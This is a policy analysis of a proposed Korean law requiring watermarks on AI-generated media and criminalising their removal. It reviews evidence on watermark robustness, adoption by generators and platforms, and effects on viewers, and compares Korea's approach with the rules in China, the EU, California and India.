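Supporters of watermarks can reasonably reply that a mark doesn't need to stop every attacker. Many people who share a misleading video don't know it is fake and aren't trying to remove the mark. They take screenshots, trim clips and send them through apps that compress everything. If the mark survives these changes, software can still identify the video after the original caption is gone. Young and colleagues think using watermarks to recover lost records is useful against hobbyists and other unsophisticated adversaries.

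This argument is persuasive for content that starts out honestly labelled. Suppose a hobbyist makes an AI video of a fire as a joke and posts it with a hidden mark. Other people share it without saying it's a joke, and thousands believe it. A durable watermark could help identify every copy as AI-made, because they all come from a marked file.

A watermark is much less useful when the person who first posts the video wants to deceive. That person needs to remove the mark only once, or use a generator that never adds one, and every later copy will be unmarked. So even a watermark that survives 99 percent of ordinary reposts might catch very few deliberate fakes. The value of the bill's watermark requirement depends heavily on how many misleading videos started out marked, and those figures are still missing.

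The evidence supports requiring more than "a watermark". A corner logo and a strong hidden mark would both seem to satisfy the bill, but they fail under different conditions. Requiring both on realistic images and video would give viewers a visible logo and software a hidden mark it could still detect after cropping. Most deployed audio systems probably could not meet the same durability requirement today.

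The enforcement decree could set a test for each medium, with a list of ordinary edits, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of marks that the decoder must still find. It would have to set all three together, since an operator could otherwise meet a detection target by lowering its threshold. This would put Korea ahead of other governments. Nemecek and colleagues found no numerical robustness standard behind either the EU's rules or California's. The EU's code of practice names no marking technique because no single one yet meets all the law's requirements. Nemecek and colleagues still conclude from the image and video results that watermarking is "not too fragile to govern", provided that someone independent of the companies does the testing.

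## Whether marks reach viewers and change what they believe

However well a watermark survives cropping and reposting, it is useful only if the generator adds it, the platform shows it, and the viewer notices it. Researchers have tested all three steps, but seldom with Korean services or viewers.

### How many generators mark their pictures

In 2025, most marks did not reach viewers. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 image generators, mostly from the top search results on Google and Apple's App Store. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and a fake photo of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files for logos, metadata and hidden watermarks.

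They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 generators, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. The most common kind was metadata. Nine generators added a visible mark, but five let users avoid it, for example by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The Kim bill would require a watermark. Based on the results for each service, 16 of the 50 had a visible or hidden one, and only seven of those used it consistently.

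These are shares of services, not of pictures. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their output, including OpenAI, Google and Midjourney, so the share of AI pictures with some kind of mark was probably well above 38 percent. Marks were mostly missing from smaller apps built on other companies' models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply a hidden watermark for some of their models, but many apps using those models produced pictures without it. Ahn's bill would make the developer responsible for the machine-readable mark, which could fix this for apps that send requests to the developer's own servers.

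The researchers had detectors for only two kinds of hidden watermark, so they may have missed others. They also ran their test before the Korean duties applied, and none of the providers they list is based in Korea. The study therefore can't show how many operators now comply with Article 31.

A company that marks its output may not mark all of it. When *The Washington Post* looked at Sora in October 2025, OpenAI was adding a logo, signed metadata and a hidden marker to videos from the app. But the version for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata, and some paying users could download videos without the logo.

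### What platforms show

For the main test in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that its metadata named OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, and they had to click through to the video's description to see it. One clip can't give a reliable failure rate, but this one was an easy case.

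Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit the same autumn. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit of AI labelling with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved since the first audit.

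*AI disclosure on social media*, a commentary by the news industry standards body IPTC, explains that much of the variation came from incompatible metadata. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, which records AI origin in a different field. Pinterest could read Meta's field and OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's more complex ones. A platform that recognised two of the three generators would score about 67 percent.

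Ahn's bill calls for developers to use marks compatible with international technical standards, but a shared standard does not guarantee that platforms will detect the marks. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, and Pinterest still missed the marks from one of them. The standard helps viewers only if platforms can read the versions that developers use, and the bill puts no duty on platforms.

Both audits tested the platforms under favourable conditions, because the auditors uploaded files they had just made with well-known tools and didn't try to hide anything. Results would have been worse for files that had already lost their metadata in a screenshot. But platforms may have improved since March as labelling laws approached in the EU and California. Neither audit covered Naver or KakaoTalk.

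When the software misses a file, platforms mostly rely on the person who posts it to say that AI made it. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes an unlabelled TikTok video in which a voice like Trump's berated the cabinet over documents about Jeffrey Epstein. More than 3 million people watched it within days.

A logo in the footage avoids most of this trouble, because viewers can see it even if the platform does nothing. Viewers need a detector to check for a hidden watermark, which the Kim bill also seems to allow. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

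### Whether viewers notice

The best Korean evidence is from *20대 73% “구분할 수 있다” 믿었지만··· AI 이미지·영상 판별, 세대 불문 ‘혼란’* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults by the polling company 한국리서치. In December 2025, the company showed them an AI video with a line of text saying that generative AI had made it, then asked whether they had seen the text. Only 39 percent said yes, although 68 percent had agreed that people would easily notice such a label.

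| Age | Said they saw the notice |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 82% |
| 30s | 70% |
| 40s | 37% |
| 50s | 23% |
| 60s | 14% |
| 70 and over | 16% |

The age gap also matters legally, because the enforcement decree requires operators to consider their main users' age. A line of text that four in five people in their twenties notice, but only one in seven in their sixties, may not meet that requirement well for a service with many older users.

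A bigger or longer notice might work better. But people scrolling through a feed probably pay less attention than people answering a survey, and some respondents may have said yes without seeing the text. Only 2.6 percent of the people the company invited completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

Each step reduces the share of views in which someone notices a label. Suppose 80 percent of misleading AI videos come from services that mark them, platforms label half of those, and 39 percent of viewers notice the label. If every video gets the same number of views, viewers notice a label in about 16 percent of views. A logo in every marked video would raise this to about 31 percent if nobody cropped it out. The 39 percent comes from the survey, and the other figures are guesses.

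The same survey shows why people might want labels. Respondents looked at four AI images and four real photos and identified four of the eight correctly on average, no better than guessing. Young people were much more confident than old people but hardly more accurate. And 14 percent mistook all four real photos for AI images, about twice the share expected from guessing, so it is already common for people to wrongly suspect real photos.

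### How far a label changes minds

한국리서치 found that 77 percent of respondents expected mandatory labels to reduce the spread of fake images. That is a forecast, and most of the respondents had never heard of the AI Basic Act or knew only its name. To measure the effect of labels, researchers need to show the same fake to some people with a label and to others without one. *“Made with AI” 투명성의 역설* (김 and 문, 2026) studies AI labels with Korean consumers, but its subject is trust in advertised brands. The experiments on misleading pictures and videos come from the United States and Europe.

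*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels underneath. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which is like moving someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th.

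The label's wording made some difference. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and in the second experiment a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled lowered it by 0.34. The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post, but the three other labels in the first experiment made them less likely to say so. A Korean law could hardly require operators to label content as misleading, because they don't know what caption the user will write.

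*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) tested 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025 and found a larger effect from the plain label. The label made people less sure that the event in an AI picture had happened, by 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label had almost exactly the same effect, but its small print also mentioned AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The participants were 31 years old on average, and the Korean survey suggests that older people would be less likely to notice the label.

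The evidence on sharing is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two experiments with 11,044 people, reports that AI labels made people less willing to share political news posts. *It Works When It Works*, based on two experiments with political images, reports that labels persuaded people that AI had made the images but had no effect on intended engagement or perceived truth. All of these studies measure what people say they would do, not what they do with real posts.

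Video may be harder to discount than a still picture. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Viewers then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| What viewers saw in the second experiment | Average guilt rating |
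|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was fake | 0.62 |
| Control video, with noise over the incriminating words | −0.29 |

The warning removed about 63 percent of the difference between the deepfake and the control. This is a substantial effect, but viewers read the warning in full before the video started, so it was much harder to miss than a logo in the corner. Some people who believed the warning still relied on the confession. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some viewers may have treated the video as a made-up story rather than as evidence. Viewers judging a real politician would have other information to consider.

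False warnings also misled viewers. When the researchers told viewers that a genuine recording was a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. This somewhat supports the fear that a fake AI logo could discredit a real recording.

### What happens to everything without a label

Once some pictures have AI labels, people may assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by labelling only three of the six AI pictures in each feed. On a scale from 0 to 1, seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by 0.019, about a fifth of the drop for labelled ones. Most of that increase seems to have been extra trust in real photos, which is not harmful. For unlabelled AI pictures, the increase was 0.011 and not statistically significant.

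Even if the 0.011 is real, it would take about eight unlabelled fakes to cancel the benefit of labelling one. By that measure, partial labelling still helps at the rates Indicator found. But this calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful, and the unlabelled ones are more likely to come from people who want to deceive. The preprint on unintended consequences also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

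Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, describe the side effects most fully. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge true and false posts with either AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were wrong a third of the time. The results below combine the second and third groups.

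| Type of post | Correct judgements when people saw labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Rose from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| True claim, AI image | Fell |
| False claim, human-made image | Fell |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Labels helped 28 more people in every 1,000 to recognise a false post with an AI image. But overall, people became slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones, because they tended to treat the label as a sign of whether the claim was true. A charity that illustrates an accurate flood warning with an AI picture might therefore lose some readers' trust. Readers might also become more likely to trust an old war photo with a false caption, or a clip from the game Arma 3, because neither would have an AI label.

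The researchers had told everyone to look for false claims, so even the group without labels caught most of the AI fakes. People are less suspicious in an ordinary feed, so a label might help more there if they noticed it. The true posts with AI images were also partly artificial, because the researchers couldn't find enough real examples and had to rewrite captions.

These experiments suggest that a label would do only part of what the Kim bill's sponsors hope, because it would make some viewers doubt a fake but wouldn't change what many others believe. That benefit probably justifies labeling realistic news footage, where the main question is whether an event happened, but labeling a retouched wedding portrait is harder to justify.

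Labels seem to do even less against persuasion that doesn't depend on a fake event. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy, and that labelling the messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Most participants believed the label, but the quality of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

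### Harm that a label doesn't undo

Some deepfakes do harm only if somebody believes them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention criminals who cloned the voices of senior staff and tricked companies into transferring millions. This fraud fails if the employee making the payment knows that the voice is artificial. An AI doctor's recommendation of a useless medicine also fails, at least when the buyer sees the label and takes it seriously.

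Höltervennhoff and colleagues list explicit images made without consent as a harm to individuals, separate from misinformation. An accurate label on a sexual deepfake may keep viewers from believing that the person pictured posed for it, but it doesn't give that person back control over their likeness. None of the experiments above measured humiliation or distress, so a fall in perceived authenticity can't show that labels would help these victims.

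The distinction isn't limited to sexual material. In January 2026, Indicator reported on synthetic videos that mocked people who had died tragically, including Renée Good. People can know that such a video is fake and still enjoy its cruelty. A fake confession video can do both kinds of harm, since it can mislead viewers who miss the label and, on Clark and Lewandowsky's evidence, damage a reputation even among those who read the label.

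In cases involving sexual images, a hidden watermark could also help police if it identified the service that made the image, because they could then ask that service for its records. This is a reason to make files traceable rather than to warn viewers. The person pictured mainly needs platforms to find and remove the copies, which neither Article 31 nor the Kim bill requires.

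## Whether removing a mark should be a crime

According to Shin & Kim's summary, the Kim bill would add a paragraph to Article 31 of the AI Basic Act that bans tampering and one to Article 42 that sets the penalty at up to two years in prison or a criminal fine of 20 million won. Article 42 now punishes only people who leak secrets they learned through official work under the act, so tampering would be the first crime in the act that an ordinary member of the public could commit.

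### What a prosecutor would have to show

The Kim bill's summary uses the same Korean words for forging and altering, 위작 and 변작, as the Criminal Act's offences on electronic records. Article 232-2 of that act punishes people who forge or alter somebody else's private records with up to five years in prison, but only if they mean to disrupt the work that relies on those records. The summary mentions no such purpose. It also adds "damaging", a broader word that would probably cover most cases, since people passing off a fake usually delete a mark rather than invent one.

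The ban covers only marks that the bill requires. A prosecutor would have to show that the content was deepfake output and that the operator had a duty to mark it. If a newspaper adds its own "AI-generated" caption to a fake photo, a reader who crops out the caption apparently commits no offence, because the newspaper isn't the operator.

Ordinary intent would be enough unless the clause requires more. Korean courts treat people as acting intentionally if they foresee a result and accept it. Someone who compresses a video with an app they know often wipes hidden marks could be guilty even if they only wanted a smaller file. They could invoke Article 20 of the Criminal Act, which excuses conduct that doesn't violate "social rules", but it is hard to predict when a court will accept that defence.

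The maximum penalty seems to follow a drafting convention. Korean bills often pair each year of prison with 10 million won, which gives two years and 20 million won both here and in the games bill that Inven Global describes. The matching figures therefore aren't evidence that anyone compared the harm of faked news with its watermark cropped out to the harm of a missing notice in a game. The police also couldn't make an emergency arrest without a warrant, because that requires a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

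### Four people who lose a mark

If a fraudster cropped the logo off an AI video of a famous investor and used the video to sell worthless shares, the Kim bill would apply, but fraud already carries a much longer maximum sentence. The tampering charge would be most useful if police found the edited video before the fraudster had contacted anyone. Korean law punishes attempted fraud but not preparation for it, and editing the video is probably only preparation.

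Suppose a blogger crops a realistic AI picture of a beach to fit a square frame, which removes the logo, and writes underneath that AI made it. Under the bill's reported wording, the blogger would still have deliberately damaged a required mark, even though readers know the picture is AI-made.

If a messaging app deletes the metadata from every photo its users send, this may not count as tampering, because metadata alone probably isn't a watermark under the bill. If the app also wipes hidden watermarks, most senders won't know. The company might know, but Korean law punishes a company for a crime only if the statute extends the penalty to companies. The AI Basic Act has no such clause, and none appears in Shin & Kim's summary of the bill, so prosecutors would need to find an employee who knew about the marks and let the software destroy them.

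The satirist is the hardest of the four cases. A comedian makes a fake video of a press conference in which a minister apologises for the weather, removes the AI mark because it gives away the joke, and posts the video to an account that publishes only parody. The comedian removed the mark deliberately and wants to fool viewers for a few seconds.

| Person | Kim bill, as summarised | If the crime required intent to deceive |
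|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Crime | Crime |
| Blogger who credits AI | Probably a crime | No crime |
| App company | Probably no crime unless an employee knew | No crime |
| Satirist | Probably a crime | Probably no crime, if viewers would soon get the joke |

Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge the blogger, since Korean prosecutors can drop minor cases even when the evidence is good. But anyone in Korea can report a suspected crime, and a politician's supporters would have good reason to report the satirist, who could then face an unpleasant investigation even if it ended without charges.

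### Proving that a mark was there

If police find the cropped shopping-centre fire video on the friend's account, they can't tell from that copy whether it ever had a logo. The best evidence would be an earlier copy, perhaps in the chat where the user sent the file, or in the friend's photo library, since many phones keep the original after an edit. The case is simple if both versions are on one phone.

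If nobody kept the original, a hidden mark that survived the crop could identify the service that made the video. With the 48-bit mark and 41-bit threshold described earlier, only about three in 10 million unmarked files would pass by chance, so a match would be good evidence about a single video. The prosecutor would still have to prove that this file had carried a logo, because in late 2025 some paying customers could download Sora videos without one.

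Cases that involve only hidden marks would be much weaker. A mark might be missing because somebody removed it, a platform's compression destroyed it, or the operator never added it. Audio marks are so fragile that somebody accused of removing one from a cloned voice could plausibly say the messaging app destroyed it.

Many people may also have handled the file, and the prosecutor has to prove which of them removed the mark. Skilled removers would leave little evidence, so the easiest people to convict would be those who cropped out a logo on their own phone and did not delete the original.

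Better records would help investigators. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (서, 2026) reports that Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor in Seoul, called on 30 November for a legal duty to keep the technical documents and logs that criminal investigations need. Shin was talking about AI crime in general. For tampering cases, an operator would need to keep a fingerprint of each output and a note of the marks it had added. That would amount to a record of everything people generate, which is a lot to collect in order to catch people who crop videos.

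문 reported that Jeong recommended that game studios keep internal logs. Those logs wouldn't be enough, because they would record which scenery AI made but not what a player did to a screenshot.

### What other Korean laws already punish

The closest existing offence protects rights management information, which is data that identifies a work, its owner or its terms of use, such as a photographer's name in a photo file. Article 104-3 of the Copyright Act bans deliberately removing or altering this information, or adding false information, if the person knows or carelessly fails to realise that doing so would cause or hide copyright infringement.

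The criminal penalty is narrower than the ban. It applies only to people who act as a business or for profit, and not to those who were merely careless about the infringement. The offence seldom covers removing an AI label, because a notice that AI made a picture doesn't identify an owner. Still, Korean lawmakers have written a removal offence before, and they confined it to people with a bad purpose and a commercial motive.

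| Law or bill | Conduct | Further requirement | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Act | Removing or altering rights information | Knowledge of infringement; business or profit | 3 years or 30 million won |
| Sexual crimes law | Making or distributing a sexual fake of a real person | Against the person's will | 7 years or 50 million won |
| Election law | Using a realistic deepfake in the 90 days before a vote | For campaigning | 7 years or 50 million won |
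| Games bill | Damaging or altering an AI notice | None reported | 2 years or 20 million won |
| Kim bill | Damaging, forging or altering a required mark | None reported | 2 years or 20 million won |

The sexual crimes law applies whether or not a fake carries a mark, but the fake must show a real person. Jung reports that a court in Goyang acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-made nude images on Telegram because the evidence didn't establish that they showed any real victims. A bill led by Huh Young of the Democratic Party would also cover realistic fictional people, with up to seven years in prison for making or distributing such material and up to three for possessing it. The tampering ban would have helped in Goyang only if the images had carried marks and the defendant had removed them.

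The election law bans realistic deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled. Outside that period, campaign deepfakes are legal but must carry a notice. Leaving it out can bring an administrative fine of up to 10 million won, or a heavier penalty if the video also spreads falsehoods about a candidate. Under the Kim bill, someone could go to prison for cropping the generator's logo off a harmless campaign video, but would face only the administrative fine under the election law for posting a similar video without the required notice.

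The fire video doesn't involve a candidate or a request for money, but prosecutors could still use Article 314 of the Criminal Act if the video kept customers away from the shopping centre. That article punishes obstructing a business by spreading false information, with up to five years in prison. Network defamation law covers many fakes about real people if whoever posted them meant to harm someone's reputation.

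The July amendment to the Network Act lets courts award civil damages of up to five times the proven losses, according to JURIST's *South Korea assembly passes controversial ‘fake news’ bill amid free press fears*. The draft decree that Shin & Kim summarized in May would limit the increased damages to people who earn money from their posts, have published at least three in the previous three months, and have either 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 views a month. The increased damages could therefore apply to the big account that reposts the cropped fire video, which the Kim bill doesn't cover, but not to a friend who posts one video for fun.

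The new offence would mostly add three kinds of conduct to what is already criminal. The first is removing the mark from a convincing fake that misleads the public but has no identifiable victim, such as one showing a flood in an unnamed town. The second is removing marks for other people without posting anything. The third is putting a false AI mark on a genuine recording to discredit it, which existing offences would cover only in some circumstances. These are real gaps, but existing offences already cover most of the fakes behind the worst cases in Korea, which involve sexual images and fraud.

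### Prison for the user, a fine for the operator

An operator that ignores a corrective order risks an administrative fine of 30 million won. That is more than the Kim bill's criminal fine, but it carries no prison term or criminal record. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, it amounts to 0.003 percent of revenue.

Harm doesn't explain this imbalance, because an operator that adds no marks affects far more videos than one person with a cropping tool. Its staff can also learn the rules more easily than the public can.

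Korean food law offers some support for punishing removal more heavily than failure to label. Under the law on origin labels, a shop that doesn't label the origin of its meat faces an administrative fine of up to 10 million won. A shop that damages or changes an origin label in order to confuse customers faces up to seven years in prison. A heavier penalty for changing a label makes sense because that takes a decision, while leaving one off can be an oversight. But the food law's heavier penalty requires a purpose of confusing people, and the Kim bill, as summarised, has no such requirement.

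The imbalance would be easier to defend if operators also faced a serious penalty for deliberate or repeated failures. A penalty tied to revenue would be serious without involving prison. 서 reports that the draft plan for a law to protect users of AI services includes revenue-based surcharges for prohibited acts and ignored orders, along with criminal penalties for some serious acts. The plan doesn't specifically mention watermarks.

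### Rules in China, the EU, California and India

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, come closest to the Kim bill. Article 10 forbids any organisation or individual to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal the required labels. It also forbids supplying tools or services for doing so, and requires people who post AI content to declare it. The measures leave punishment to other laws and regulations.

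Chinese platforms must check a file's metadata for a mark and show viewers a notice if they find one. An AI service in China may give a user a copy without a visible label on request, but it must explain the user's own duty to label the copy and must keep records for at least six months. Someone who wants a clean image for a poster can therefore get one lawfully. The Kim bill, as summarized by Shin & Kim, has no such option.

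Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to add machine-readable marks and professional users to disclose deepfakes. An amendment gave systems already on the market a few extra months to add the marks. People acting privately have no duties under the article, and it does not make removing a mark an offence for them. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice asked providers to ban tampering with marks through their terms of use. A user who broke such a term might lose their account but would not face prison.

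California's AI Transparency Act has also applied since 2 August 2026. It requires AI generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. From January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. This ban applies to the platform company, not to a person who crops a file.

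India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that make synthetic content to label it and embed a permanent record or identifier where technically feasible. They may not let users remove the label or the record. Large social networks must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. A company that breaks these rules risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

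| Place | Who must mark | Who must preserve marks | Removal by individuals | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI services; people who post must declare | Platforms must check for marks and show a notice | Banned if malicious | Set by other laws |
| EU | Providers; professional users disclose deepfakes | No duty on platforms in Article 50 | No ban in Article 50 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
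| California | Large AI generators | Large platforms, from January 2027 | No ban in the act | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| India | Services that make synthetic content | The same services; large networks must show labels | No separate offence | Loss of protection from liability |

None of the four sets of labelling rules includes a prison term for an individual who removes a mark, but they punish companies more severely than Korea does. The EU's maximum fine for the company with revenue of 1 trillion won would be about 30 billion won, a thousand times Korea's maximum.

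There is little enforcement to learn from. California's and the EU's duties are only four months old. China's internet regulator began a campaign against AI misuse, including missing labels, in April 2025, before the measures took effect. By June it had reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts. Those totals include many other kinds of misuse, such as apps for making fake nude images, and don't show how often anybody removed a label.

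### Deterrence and its limits

The removal guides that Digital Today describes give supporters of a criminal ban a decent argument. Currently, a YouTuber can explain how to remove an AI logo, and viewers have no reason to think that removing it is wrong. If removal were a crime, people would have a clear reason to think so and some would stop. Schools, employers and platforms could also cite the law in their own rules.

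The people who stop removing marks because it is a crime are likely to be the least dangerous. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A student who posts under a real name can expect to be caught, but a fraudster with a disposable account may not care whether the maximum sentence for tampering is two years or five.

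Anonymity doesn't always protect offenders, though, as the large number of arrests for deepfake sex crimes suggests. But those investigations had high priority and victims who could give evidence. Police would be unlikely to put the same effort into finding someone who cropped a logo out of a video unless the video caused panic or was part of another crime, and then they could usually investigate the other crime.

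Foreign services pose a similar problem. In August 2024 Kim Nam-chul, an official at the science ministry, said that Telegram had no servers in Korea and was hard to reach even when the authorities knew of violations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. Telegram has since become somewhat more cooperative. By January 2025 it had given Korean police user data in a major sexual exploitation case, though it would probably be less willing to act on a request about a missing watermark.

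An offender living abroad would be even harder to prosecute. Korea's Criminal Act applies to Koreans anywhere, but a foreigner who harms a Korean from abroad is generally punishable only if the act is also a crime where it happened. Extradition usually has the same condition. Removing an AI mark isn't in itself a crime in California or under the EU's AI Act, so the Kim bill would have little force against people there.

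Targeting removal tools might work better, since a popular removal app has far fewer makers than users. Korean lawmakers have proposed this approach for smart glasses. *New bills target stealth recording with AI glasses* (Jung, 2026) describes a Democratic Party bill that would require recording indicators people can't switch off and ban tools designed to disable them. The sanctions in that package are administrative fines. For AI marks, the ban would have to cover only tools designed mainly for removal, because every photo editor can crop out a mark. It would also need an exemption for researchers who test whether watermarks survive attacks.

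### What an intent requirement would change

Lee Dae-hee, a law professor at Korea University, argued at an Assembly hearing in January 2024 for penalties against deleting or altering AI labels. But Lee said the penalties should take account of whether the person acted intentionally or negligently and whether there was deception or fraud, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sanctions Must Be Established to Enforce AI-Generated Content Disclosure*. The Kim bill's summary leaves open whether either factor would matter.

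A law against removing marks would need careful wording. Cho In-cheol's Network Act bill bans "arbitrary" removal, according to The Asia Business Daily, and China's measures use "maliciously". A satirist could learn little from either word about whether removing a mark would be a crime. In 2010 Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a crime of spreading false communications with intent to harm the "public interest", because people couldn't know in advance what that phrase covered. A tampering offence that depended on harm to society would be open to the same challenge.

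A narrower clause could punish someone who removes a required mark intending others to take the content for a record of a real event. Intent is a question of fact, and the evidence is often in the post itself. If the friend posts the cropped fire video with the caption "Breaking: fire in Seoul", a court can infer the intent. The clause would not punish the blogger who credits AI, or someone who crops a video to fit a phone screen but says in the caption that it is artificial.

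Prosecutors would lose some cases because of this. A person who strips marks for paying customers may not care what the customers do with the files, so the clause would have to include people who know that a customer plans to deceive. Someone could also post the cropped video without a caption and deny wanting to mislead anyone. Still, these people are easier to investigate than an expert who removes a hidden mark without leaving a trace, and prosecutors wouldn't catch that expert under the existing wording either.

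Requiring prosecutors to prove actual harm, such as lost money or damage to a business, is less attractive. The offence would mostly repeat fraud and obstruction of business, and it would not cover a convincing fake that police find before it spreads. Harm could instead determine the sentence, with prison reserved for removals that were part of a fraud or put people in danger.

Replacing the crime with an administrative fine, as Cho and Lee Sang-hwi propose, would remove the threat of prison but could penalise more people. Korea's general law on administrative fines allows them for negligence as well as intent. A user who carelessly destroyed a hidden watermark could therefore be fined under those bills, despite having a good defence to the criminal charge. The blogger would still need an exception for removals that mislead nobody.

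Requiring intent to deceive could also fix the bill's odd treatment of reposting. If the offence covered anyone who knowingly posts a fake as real after its mark has been removed, the account owner who shows the fire video to a million people would be liable along with the friend who cropped it. The Copyright Act already bans distributing a work while knowing that somebody has removed its rights information, which could serve as a model.
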